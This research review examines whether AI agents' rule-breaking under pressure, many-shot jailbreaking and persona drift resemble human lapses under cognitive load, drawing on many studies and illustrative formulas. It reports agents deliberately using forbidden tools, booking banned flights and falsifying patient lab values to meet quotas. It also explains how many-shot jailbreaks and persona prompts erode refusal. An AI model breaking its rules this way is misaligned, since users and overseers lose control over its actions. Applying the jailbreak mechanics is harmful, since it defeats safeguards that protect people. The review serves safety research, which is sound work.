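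Averaged over all twelve models, use of the forbidden tool rose from 18.6% to 46.9%. Yet when Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, they identified the tool as off limits in more than 99% of scenarios.

The rise overstates the effect of pressure, because a full run gives the agent thirteen rounds in which to break the rule and the baseline gives it one. If the average chance of a violation stayed at q in every round, the share of runs with at least one violation could be as high as

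1 − (1 − q)^13

The true figure would usually be lower, since some scenarios are riskier than others and a second violation in the same run adds nothing. GPT-4o's result is just under this ceiling, so repetition alone could in principle account for it. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached twice its ceiling, so its chance of a violation must have risen during the run. The growing record of failed attempts may have contributed as much to that rise as the urgent messages did. A run with twelve neutral messages would have separated the two effects.

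Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its description and the warnings about it. The goal and the pressure stayed the same, yet o4-mini's use of the tool rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. In the toy model, g had not changed, so the rule must have had less influence, which looks like a lapse. But the new name might also have made the act seem less serious, in which case the model weighed the same considerations and gave the rule less weight.

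### Overload and excuses

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, claim to have found that small models break rules through lapses, while large ones choose to break them. They adapted three existing tests of agents, added a medical scenario, and imposed strict rules that conflict with the tasks' goals. In one task, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight, but the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent apologised and explained that no permitted route existed when the wording was not urgent, but decided to book a flight as an exception when it was.

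The table compares low and high pressure across all the tasks. A task counts as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to do it. A well-explained refusal also counts when no permitted solution exists.

| Model | Rules obeyed, low pressure | Rules obeyed, high pressure | Tasks achieved, low pressure | Tasks achieved, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
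| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

GPT-4o obeyed fewer rules but achieved more, which overload doesn't easily explain, because an overloaded agent should get worse at both. Qwen3-8B did get worse at both, but so did Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the contrast between small and large models is less clear than Jiang and Tang suggest.

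The evidence for this is mainly the agents' written reasoning. GPT-4o rated how elaborately each model justified breaking rules, and gave Qwen3-8B 1.6 out of 5 and itself 4.6. But a small model might score low simply because it writes poor excuses. The effect of reminders is better evidence. When the instructions stated the rules prominently and repeatedly, Qwen3-32B's compliance under high pressure rose from 32.8% to 40.9%, while GPT-4o's fell from 54.5% to 51.1%. Having GPT-4o criticise its own plan before acting did not help either (52.9%). Under the toy model, these results suggest that Qwen3-32B was partly lapsing and GPT-4o was not. But the reminder also raised Qwen3-32B's compliance under low pressure, by 6.5 points, so most of the improvement had little to do with pressure.

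Reasoning before answering can make models more honest instead of leading them to produce excuses. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in several families of models, using moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. If time to reason strengthens the honesty rule, a lie told without reasoning resembles a lapse. However, the written reasoning was often a poor predictor of what the model then did. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers are the more stable state of the network, and that generating any deliberation tends to move the model towards them. On that account, honesty is the default rather than the result of later training that hides an old dishonest tendency.

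### Pressure towards caution

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) mostly found that pressure made coding agents more careful. If conflict simply uncovered what a model did before its safety training, pressure should have made them more careless. They gave the agents twelve programming requests in a row under a standing rule that favoured one value over another. For instance, one rule required the agent to leave user records intact so that the data stayed useful, and its counterpart required the agent to anonymise them. They tested each rule with and without pressure, which came from comments in the code that argued for the opposing value.

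GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to leave records intact without pressure, but broke it almost every time once the comments appealed to privacy. It almost never broke the rule to anonymise, with or without pressure. When a rule put efficiency above security, comments about security raised its violation rate to 100% by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 also moved towards privacy under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from it, and Saebo and colleagues suspect that Grok's safety training was weaker.

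The scoring used by Saebo and colleagues also helps to distinguish lapses from deliberate violations. One check looked only at the code, while in the other, a second model searched the record for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. The two checks agreed in the efficiency test, so GPT-5 mini was breaking its rule deliberately. In a test of convenience against security, it broke the rule increasingly often even without pressure, but the second check did not find matching plans. The researchers interpreted those violations as failures of ability.

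The comments in the code are arguments, so this pressure is not content-neutral. The direction of drift also doesn't prove that the model learned the winning value in post-training. It may have picked up the same preference in pretraining, from programmers' writing, which often warns about privacy and security.

### One conflict, many outcomes

Models also resolve the same conflict very differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on 40 simulated workplace tasks in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. In one task, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day. Only 30 qualified, and another 25 had a laboratory value just above the limit. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, decided without evidence that the 25 values were probably typing errors and overwrote them all.

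Every task came in two versions with the same files, tools and rules. One version demanded the outcome, while the other only mentioned it as a target. Both applied some pressure, so there was no neutral baseline. Averaged over the twelve models, serious violations occurred in 33.5% of runs with the demand and 29.2% with the target. The wording mattered much less than which model was used. Grok 4.20 committed violations in 62.8% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 committed none in 80 runs, although this is still compatible with failures in up to about 9% of such scenarios.

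These results qualify the argument of Wei and colleagues, because a conflict between goals evidently does not force a model to break the rule. But they were right that ability alone does not determine whether a model breaks it. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general ability and its use of forbidden tools, and Li and colleagues found that violations rose from the previous generation in four model families and fell in five.

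### Adding load to a fixed conflict

Adding load while keeping the conflict the same would test the two explanations more directly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Technical Report*. Their agent manages a simulated stock fund and is given one goal, such as low emissions, while it receives emails and news reports that favour another, such as profit. They measured drift as the difference from a run without pressure, so an agent that puts 80% of the budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it has a drift of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit.

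In a harder version, the agent pursued profit temporarily, for up to 64 simulated quarters, and then had to return to cutting emissions. Most agents drifted further from that goal after longer profit phases. To test whether the length of the text was responsible, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's record of pursuing profit, for phases of up to 32 quarters, with an equally long run of a single repeated token. They kept the conflicting pressure that came afterwards. The agent then mostly kept to its goal, with much less drift on nearly every measure and only slightly more as the filler got longer.

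This counts against load as the main cause of drift, although the repeated token may have been a weak load. Gong's experiments on the n-back task suggest that models have trouble mainly with material similar to what they need, and a repeated token is about as dissimilar as text can be. A better load would be a demanding task unrelated to emissions or profit.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had newer models manage the same fund. Under pressure alone, these models barely drifted over 30 quarters, while the older GPT-4o-mini still did. But several began to drift when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its original goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to that goal. A record of another agent's bad trades contains examples of the behaviour, so the newer models' drift can't be attributed to load either.

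### An old behaviour or a new compromise?

The best argument that conflict brings back an old behaviour is that pretrained models learn from human writing, in which many people break rules when the stakes are high. A model fresh from pretraining might well continue a tense exchange with a violation. Post-training then makes violations rare in calm conditions. An urgent message would restore the kind of text in which a violation is likely to come next, and the model could break the rule even while acknowledging it. This would explain why the agents in PropensityBench used a tool that they had almost unanimously described as forbidden.

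The evidence more directly supports the idea of a new compromise. GPT-4o achieved more when it broke more rules, GPT-5 mini planned its violations, and the direction of drift depended on which value the rule opposed. Post-training also teaches models to complete tasks for users. An agent that falsifies patient records to meet a quota is doing a job it did not have before that training, so it is unclear what earlier behaviour could be returning.

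Testing the pretrained versions of these models on the same conflicts would help to decide between the two, but none of these experiments did so. A pretrained model makes a poor agent, but an experimenter could show it the record of a run up to the moment of decision and measure the probability it assigns to each tool. We would learn little from the average across scenarios, just as we learned little from the average number of chocolates in the snack study. If an old behaviour returns under pressure, the agent should break rules in the scenarios where its pretrained version favours the forbidden tool.

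Developers could also test whether the violations come from pretraining or post-training by taking one pretrained model and training one copy mainly to finish tasks and another mainly to respect limits. If both copies broke rules in the same scenarios under pressure, their shared pretraining would be the likely source. If the violations instead depended on what each copy had been rewarded for, they would come from post-training. Comparing Grok with Claude can't separate these causes, because the two models differ in pretraining as well.

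## Are many examples in a prompt a distraction or evidence?

Many-shot prompting places dozens or hundreds of examples of a behaviour, such as breaking a rule, in the prompt before the real question, and models often continue the behaviour. Most of the evidence suggests that this is ordinary learning from examples, rather than a long prompt acting as a load that crowds out what the model learned in training. But learning from examples does not explain some effects of the prompt's length and the order of the examples.

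### The 2024 finding

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes prompts containing examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. Models still refused after a handful of examples, but Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers on subjects such as violence and deception more often as the number rose towards 256, the most the researchers tried.

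The trend followed a power law, which Anil (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, the conference paper on this research, reports for up to hundreds of examples. Let L be the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is high when the model finds the answer improbable. After n examples it is roughly

L(n) = C × n^(−α)

Each doubling of n then shrinks L by the same factor. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves L. A plot of L against n on logarithmic axes is a straight line, with a height set by C and a slope set by α.

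Claude 2.0's results on harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve as the jailbreak, so Anthropic explained the jailbreak as in-context learning. Larger models often needed fewer examples, which fits this explanation because they tend to be better at in-context learning. If overload were the cause, we would more naturally expect larger models to need more examples, since they were more resistant to interference in Wang and Sun's experiments.

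Newer models resist better, but their resistance still weakens as the examples accumulate. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave harmful answers after 32 to 256 examples. With 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 10.7% of harmful requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 12.1%. Two small models had higher rates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. The paper's main table lists both 63.5% and 39.5% under 32 examples, so the rates are more trustworthy than the example counts.

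### Belief as a sum

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the examples as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. Let c be the hypothesis that the assistant has some trait, such as narcissism, c′ the hypothesis that it does not, and x the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

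Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + accumulated evidence

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Bigelow and colleagues assume that later examples count for less, in line with the power law. If the nth example adds A × n^(−α), then N examples together add about A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α). Writing b for the log prior odds and γ for A/(1 − α) gives

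log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of an answer that fits the trait is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). "Belief" here means only this probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training has left the trait with log prior odds of −6 and that the evidence from N examples is 1.2√N.

| Examples | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 0.08 |
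| 25 | 6.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 0.97 |

The probability climbs steeply in the middle even though the evidence grows more and more slowly. Someone who stopped testing at nine examples would have little warning of what happens at 64. Gradually growing evidence can therefore produce a sudden collapse of refusal, even if no limited store has filled up.

The model also covers steering, in which an experimenter adds a multiple m of some direction to the activations. Bigelow and colleagues found the direction for each trait in the same way as Arditi and colleagues found the one for refusal. If the model represents the trait along that direction, steering should shift the log odds by a fixed amount whatever the prompt contains, just as a different prior would:

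log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Setting this to zero gives the number of examples at which the trait becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the illustration, N* is 25. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds lowers N* to about 6, and steering that subtracts 3 raises it to about 56.

### Five personas

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five personas that models rarely adopt unprompted: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, they showed the model 1,000 statements and asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would say them. "No" was the answer in character for half the statements, so a model could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

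The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B up to 128 examples at 29 steering strengths. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to these averages, separately for each model and persona.

The researchers repeatedly left out the results for a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. For Llama, the predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlations for the other two models were about as high. The formula also predicted the crossover point N*, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It fitted the much larger Llama-3.1-70B equally well, though that model took on a persona after only a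 few examples.

The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because probabilities that rise smoothly from near zero to near one are easy to predict from neighbouring values. The researchers tested their predictions on left-out steering strengths but never on left-out numbers of examples, so they didn't test whether a short prompt can forecast the effect of a long one. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, and in one further model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Saying yes to a narcissistic remark is also much less than writing a full answer to a harmful request.

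In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues tested forecasts from short prompts on small models trained on artificial text. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. A formula derived from Bayes' rule had the smallest error, 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for a simple power law. But when they fitted whole curves from models with further training, four formulas had errors between 6.8% and 7.0%, and the Bayesian one was slightly worse than the others. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model computes anything like Bayes' rule.

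### Persuasion without an old disposition

If the belief account is roughly right, many-shot prompting gives a model evidence rather than distracting it. The examples change which behaviour the model treats as appropriate to the conversation. The eight digits that Friese and colleagues had people remember in their 2008 snack study, by contrast, were irrelevant to the choice. In the formula, such digits would add no evidence, so the log odds would stay at −6 however many there were. Many-shot prompting therefore fails the first test for an analogue of load, because the prompt supplies the behaviour that then appears.

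A guest who sees everyone else at the table eating with their fingers may do the same. We would not conclude that the guest had been holding back this habit at home.

Bigelow and colleagues asked a model to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, after giving it examples that switched the labels by a fixed rule. The model had no earlier habit of using the switched labels, so there was none for training to suppress. The formula still predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, but the curve had the same shape, so that shape is not evidence of a suppressed disposition.

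The personas appeared sooner than the switched labels, and researchers sometimes take fast relearning as a sign that a model has retained something. But the speed also depends on how clearly the examples point to one behaviour and how good the model is at in-context learning.

It is easier to tell what survives training when we know what the model did beforehand. Arora and colleagues controlled this by first training small models on equal amounts of text from five artificial random processes. They then trained each model further on only one process and prompted it with examples from the others. A modest amount of further training sharply lowered the prior for the other four processes but left the models' knowledge of them largely intact, so examples could restore the earlier behaviour. Heavier training reduced the knowledge too, and larger models needed more training before the examples stopped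 working.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. According to their analysis, post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour harder to learn from examples. The model had therefore kept its ability to follow examples of harmful answers. Post-training changed the prior, which comes closer to describing what the model tends to do without such examples.

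A similar account assumes the buried tendency from the start. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, describe a model trained for safety as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful one:

P(answer) = λ × P_harmful(answer) + (1 − λ) × P_safe(answer)

In their view, safety training makes λ small but never zero, and harmful examples raise the weight of the harmful mode again. But a language model gives almost every continuation some probability above zero, so a tiny λ is nearly guaranteed even for behaviour the model has never shown.

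Zhang and colleagues offer evidence for two modes. They recorded activations from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, with different sets of examples in the prompt. Statistically, two clusters fitted the activations better than one, three or four. However, the researchers varied whether the examples were harmful or benign, so the clusters may reflect two kinds of prompt rather than two characters within the model.

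### How much of the effect is length?

Kim and colleagues found that harmless or meaningless filler weakened refusal about as much as harmful examples did, and that length mattered more than the number of examples. This is hard to explain if examples work as evidence, because meaningless text isn't evidence of anything. However, those prompts also contained an adversarial instruction, and when a safe instruction replaced it, the models largely resisted.

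One explanation is that the instruction gave the model a reason to produce the suppressed behaviour, and the filler weakened its control over that behaviour. That would be close to a load effect, though not a pure one. Harmless questions with helpful answers may also be evidence, since they show an assistant that answers whatever anyone asks, but that wouldn't explain the effect of meaningless text.

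Still, a prompt need not be long to change a model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B took on a new persona after a few yes-or-no questions. A long prompt is not always enough, either. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 48 examples of harmful answers, with and without a filter that removes the standard markers of who is speaking from the user's input. The model replied appropriately about 55% of the time without the filter and 99% with it. The examples were equally numerous and harmful in both cases, but they had little effect once the model no longer read them as its own earlier replies. The researchers suspect that a more capable model would have seen through the change.

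The filter was less effective against examples in which the assistant insulted the user. With it, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 4% to between 27% and 46%, depending on which of two language models judged them. This may be because the model can recognise a pattern of insults regardless of who seems to be speaking.

An experiment could separate the two influences by holding the prompt's total length fixed and varying the share made up of examples. In the invented illustration, suppose that filler alone raised the log odds by 2. The crossover would then fall from 25 examples to about 11, and each further example would still change the log odds by the same amount. The belief account would be wrong if the number of examples made no difference at a fixed length. Load would not be needed as an explanation if adding filler to a fixed number of examples had no effect. Kim and colleagues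 varied the number of examples at a fixed length, but they always included the adversarial instruction.

### Training a model to discount the examples

The first attempts at a defence suggested that training could only postpone the effect. After Anthropic trained a model to refuse questions at the end of a many-shot prompt, it took more examples to produce harmful answers, but the model still gave them eventually. Screening and altering the prompt before it reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. But the model never saw the original prompt, so this result is little help in understanding how the examples work.

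In the belief model, this kind of training lowers b but doesn't change γ. If b falls from −6 to −9 in the illustration, the crossover moves from 25 examples to about 56, which a determined user can still supply. Lowering γ would be a more thorough defence. With b at −6, cutting γ from 1.2 to 0.3 moves the crossover to 400 examples, and if γ were zero, no number of examples would be enough.

Ackerman and Panickssery's results look more like a change in γ. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot prompts that ended with a refusal or a polite reply, and others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's other abilities. Before this training, the model replied appropriately only 3% to 4% of the time when the prompt contained 48 examples of insults. Afterwards, it did so 97% to 100% of the time.

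Training had changed the line's slope as well as its height. In three of four collections of many-shot prompts, adding examples no longer made the bad answer more likely, and sometimes made it slightly less likely. But when given strings of ones and zeros with each digit marked as odd or even, the model worked out the rule as well as before, so training had left in-context learning intact and made the model discount one kind of example.

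The researchers also tried to block the attack by steering the model's activations. Each version was either too weak to help or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. We would expect this if harmful and harmless examples work through the same mechanism, though failing to find a method that blocks only the attack is weak evidence that none exists.

These results all come from one small model, tested with a context window of 8,192 tokens. In the fourth collection, the harmful answer still became more likely with every example, though more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the defence would start to fail there at around 256 examples, in a prompt about four times as long as the window. The Anthropic study tested larger models with that many examples, and its trend did not flatten. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better result to training data that included filtered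 prompts.

### One safe example at the end

Chen and colleagues tried to defend the model without changing its weights, by adding to the prompt a single fixed example in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The example's effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depended almost entirely on where in the prompt they put it. The last two columns of the table convert the percentages to log odds. This conversion is approximate because each percentage is an average over many requests.

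| Place of the safe example | Harmful answers | Log odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 0.55 | |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 0.32 | −0.23 |
| Among them | 42.5% | −0.30 | −0.86 |
| At the end, after the real request | 4.2% | −3.13 | −3.68 |

By this measure, the same example counted sixteen times as much at the end as at the start. An older defence that inserts ten safe examples lowered the rate only to 55.0%.

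A model that simply adds up evidence would not behave like this. If safe and harmful examples carried equal weight, one refusal would cancel only one harmful answer, and dozens would remain. Bigelow and colleagues' formula makes the behaviour harder to explain, because it gives later examples less weight than earlier ones. With the invented numbers, the first example adds 1.2 to the log odds and the thirty-third adds about 0.1. Their experiments could not have revealed this problem because they never mixed examples for and against a persona.

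Chen and colleagues explain the result differently, comparing the prompt to a brief course of harmful training. They tracked the activations for a fixed harmful request as they added more examples before it. In two small models, the activations moved gradually from the region of harmful requests to the region of harmless ones, and after sixteen examples they were entirely on the harmless side. The researchers argue that each example acts like one step of training on that example. They suggest that a single refusal can undo many such steps because safety training has tied a wide range of harmful requests to one compact region for refusal.

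The mathematics behind this is less conclusive than they claim. They define the altered activations as those that a training step would have produced, then calculate which way that step would move them. This shows what follows if examples act like training, but not that they do. Their account also doesn't explain why position mattered so much, because it adds the harmful and safe shifts together, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum.

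The drift is also ambiguous. A model refuses harmful requests when they appear alone, so movement towards the harmless region could mean either that the model no longer represents the request as harmful or that it will no longer refuse.

Perhaps the safe example works as a reminder, like the repeated rule in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. The same example cut the success rate of a gradual-escalation attack from 77.0% to zero, even though that attack does not rely on many examples that a refusal would have to outweigh. If a reminder is enough, part of the many-shot effect is a lapse after all.

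Chen and colleagues' figures for harmless requests count against the simpler explanation that the model just continues the refusal it has most recently read. Llama refused 9.2% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in one collection with the safe example in place and 9.0% without it, so it evidently did not copy the refusal regardless of the question. A stricter check would put harmless questions after the harmful examples and see whether the model still answered them. Replacing the safe example with a harmless question and answer of the same length would show whether it works through its content or merely by separating the request from the harmful examples.

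## Why do models slip out of their trained character in long conversations?

In a long conversation, the model writes much of its own context. Post-training gives a chat model a character, usually a polite and cautious assistant. Persona drift is movement away from this character as a conversation goes on. It can be trivial, as when a model that normally denies having preferences names a favourite programming language, or dangerous, as when a model agrees with a user's delusions.

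A person's manner may change over a long evening because they are tired, because they are reacting to what someone has just said, or because they are sticking to a position they took earlier. These explanations predict different things for a language model. Fatigue, the only one that would be much like cognitive load, should grow with the length of the conversation, whatever its subject. A reaction to recent messages should reverse when the subject changes. Consistency should depend on what the model has already said.

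The closest thing to fatigue in the research on models is attention decay. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models strayed from an assigned role within eight rounds of conversation. Li's team suggested that the system prompt describing the role loses influence as other text accumulates. Patel and colleagues (2026) add that models lack executive control, the ability to focus harder on a task as distractions increase. This account fits a role written in the prompt better than the assistant's trained character, which, like trained refusals, depends on the weights.

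### A map of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the trained character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They drew up 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and pirate, and wrote five system prompts for each with another model's help. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, because a diplomat and a cynic would answer it differently.

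A language model judged which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a role vector. They made separate vectors for full and partial performances of a role, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors for each model. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to capture 70% of the variation among roles.

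The main direction was much the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. When the models answered as themselves, their average activations were close to the consultant's end, 0.03 away on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles. On the next nine directions, they were at least 0.27 from either end.

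Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis by a subtraction like the one that gave Arditi and colleagues the refusal direction:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default assistant − average of the fully played roles

The axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 to the main direction in the middle layer of every model. A model's position is how far its activations lie along this axis, and a lower value means the model is less like the default assistant.

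When the researchers pushed activations along the axis, away from the assistant's end, the models took on other identities more readily. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushed further, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

The map is incomplete, since the directions that distinguish roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations when models answer ordinary chat messages. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a straight line can capture the whole character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction to measure how far a model has moved into a role, but does not treat it as the only possible direction for the assistant.

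### The axis before post-training

To judge whether drift brings back something that post-training suppressed, we need to know what the model was like before post-training. Lu and colleagues gave the pretrained version of Gemma answers written by the post-trained version and repeated their analysis. The resulting directions were nearly identical in the two versions. The pretrained model therefore already distinguished between characters such as consultants and ghosts, which it would need to do to predict human writing well. Because the post-trained model wrote the answers, this doesn't show which character the pretrained model would have adopted by itself.

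A second experiment comes closer to answering that question. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end of the axis, the models' completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant is built mainly from helpful human characters already present in the pretrained model, and that post-training added further associations, such as being an AI.

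The other end of the axis is an average of hermits, whales, ghosts and actors rather than a single older character, and a model that leaves the assistant's end can move towards any of them. A low position on the axis therefore shows only that the model has moved away from the assistant, whereas load in the snack study brought out a particular preference that the researchers had measured separately.

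*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a related view from a 2025 essay by the writer Nostalgebraist. On this view, post-training only partly defines the assistant as a fictional character, and the model fills in the rest with patterns from its training data. Some drift would then come from filling these gaps rather than from suppressed behaviour returning.

### Four kinds of conversation

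To see when models drift, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three models as the simulated user, and gave the model under study no system prompt.

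In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical ones, they moved much further towards the other end. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

The number of turns can't explain the difference between the coding and philosophical conversations, since both had 15. The attention decay that Li and colleagues proposed is also an unlikely cause, because there was no system prompt for the model to attend to.

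Low positions followed messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded descriptions of its experience, asked it to write in a particular author's voice, or disclosed something painful. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept it near the assistant's end. Drift in these experiments therefore depended at least partly on what users said, and a user who keeps telling a model to stop hiding behind its training gives it a reason to change character.

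### The latest message or the whole conversation?

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the latest user message alone predicts a model's position. They converted 15,000 messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fitted a regression to the position of the reply that followed. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the model's previous position. They infer that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

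That result fits an explanation based on cues better than one based on fatigue, but the regression is weaker evidence than it appears from the figures. As Lu and colleagues point out, the user's message depends on the conversation so far. For example, a user's first message probably won't ask what the end of a conversation tastes like. The 15,000 messages also came from several kinds of conversation, so part of the high R² may reflect the difference between coding and therapy conversations.

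The low figure for change is also hard to interpret. Even if the current message entirely determined the position, the change would depend partly on the previous message, which the regression did not include. But if something like fatigue shifted the model's position by the same small amount at every turn, the latest message would not predict that change either.

One of the case studies gives better evidence against fatigue. In the first message, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen's position dropped sharply as it went along with a series of unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research. Qwen's position rose again, and in half of the runs it eventually refused a new harmful request, though it had consistently complied before. By then the conversation was longer, and the opening instruction was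 still in the context. Since a tired person doesn't recover by doing more work, the change fits a response to new cues better than it fits fatigue.

### Position and harmful answers

A model that talks like a ghost is not necessarily dangerous, so Lu and colleagues tested whether its position predicts harmful behaviour, using short conversations with Qwen and the other models. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests. The correlation between its position in the first turn and its rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

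Models near the assistant's end rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, how harmful the answers were depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon's answers were more harmful. Leaving the trained character therefore allows harm but doesn't guarantee it. These conversations had only two turns, so they can't show whether length itself causes harm.

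The researchers also tried to stop the drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum, the model's activations become

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the activations lie at 8, the minimum of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If they lie at 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves them up to 5. Capping therefore changes the activations only when the model drifts out of character. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded across all roles, which was close to the default assistant's average. They applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

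The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, these worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without the persona. Capping removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers in Qwen and Llama without lowering their performance on four tests of ability. However, the researchers had chosen which layers to cap and where to set the cap based on results on these same measures.

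The evidence for long conversations consists of individual cases. In one, Llama endorsed an isolated user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping on, the model recognised serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Such replays show that position contributes to the harm, since nothing else in the set-up had changed, but they don't show what moved the model in the first place.

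Capping also doesn't reverse every change that comes with a shift along the axis. In *Social Priors* (2026), versions of Qwen3-32B with further training had shifted away from the assistant's end. Capping them didn't change the trained behaviour under study, so the shift had accompanied that behaviour without causing it.

### The same question after different histories

Keeping the final question fixed and varying what comes before it separates the effect of the history from that of the latest message more cleanly. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, using real, donated programming sessions. They copied the context at various points, added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language is, and discarded the copy after the answer. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure.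 A language model scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully like an assistant).

In the most closely studied session, the scores of 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.30 points between the two histories. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower after the real session than after the filler, while Claude Opus 4.1's score hardly differed. The filler was equally long, so length did not cause these gaps.

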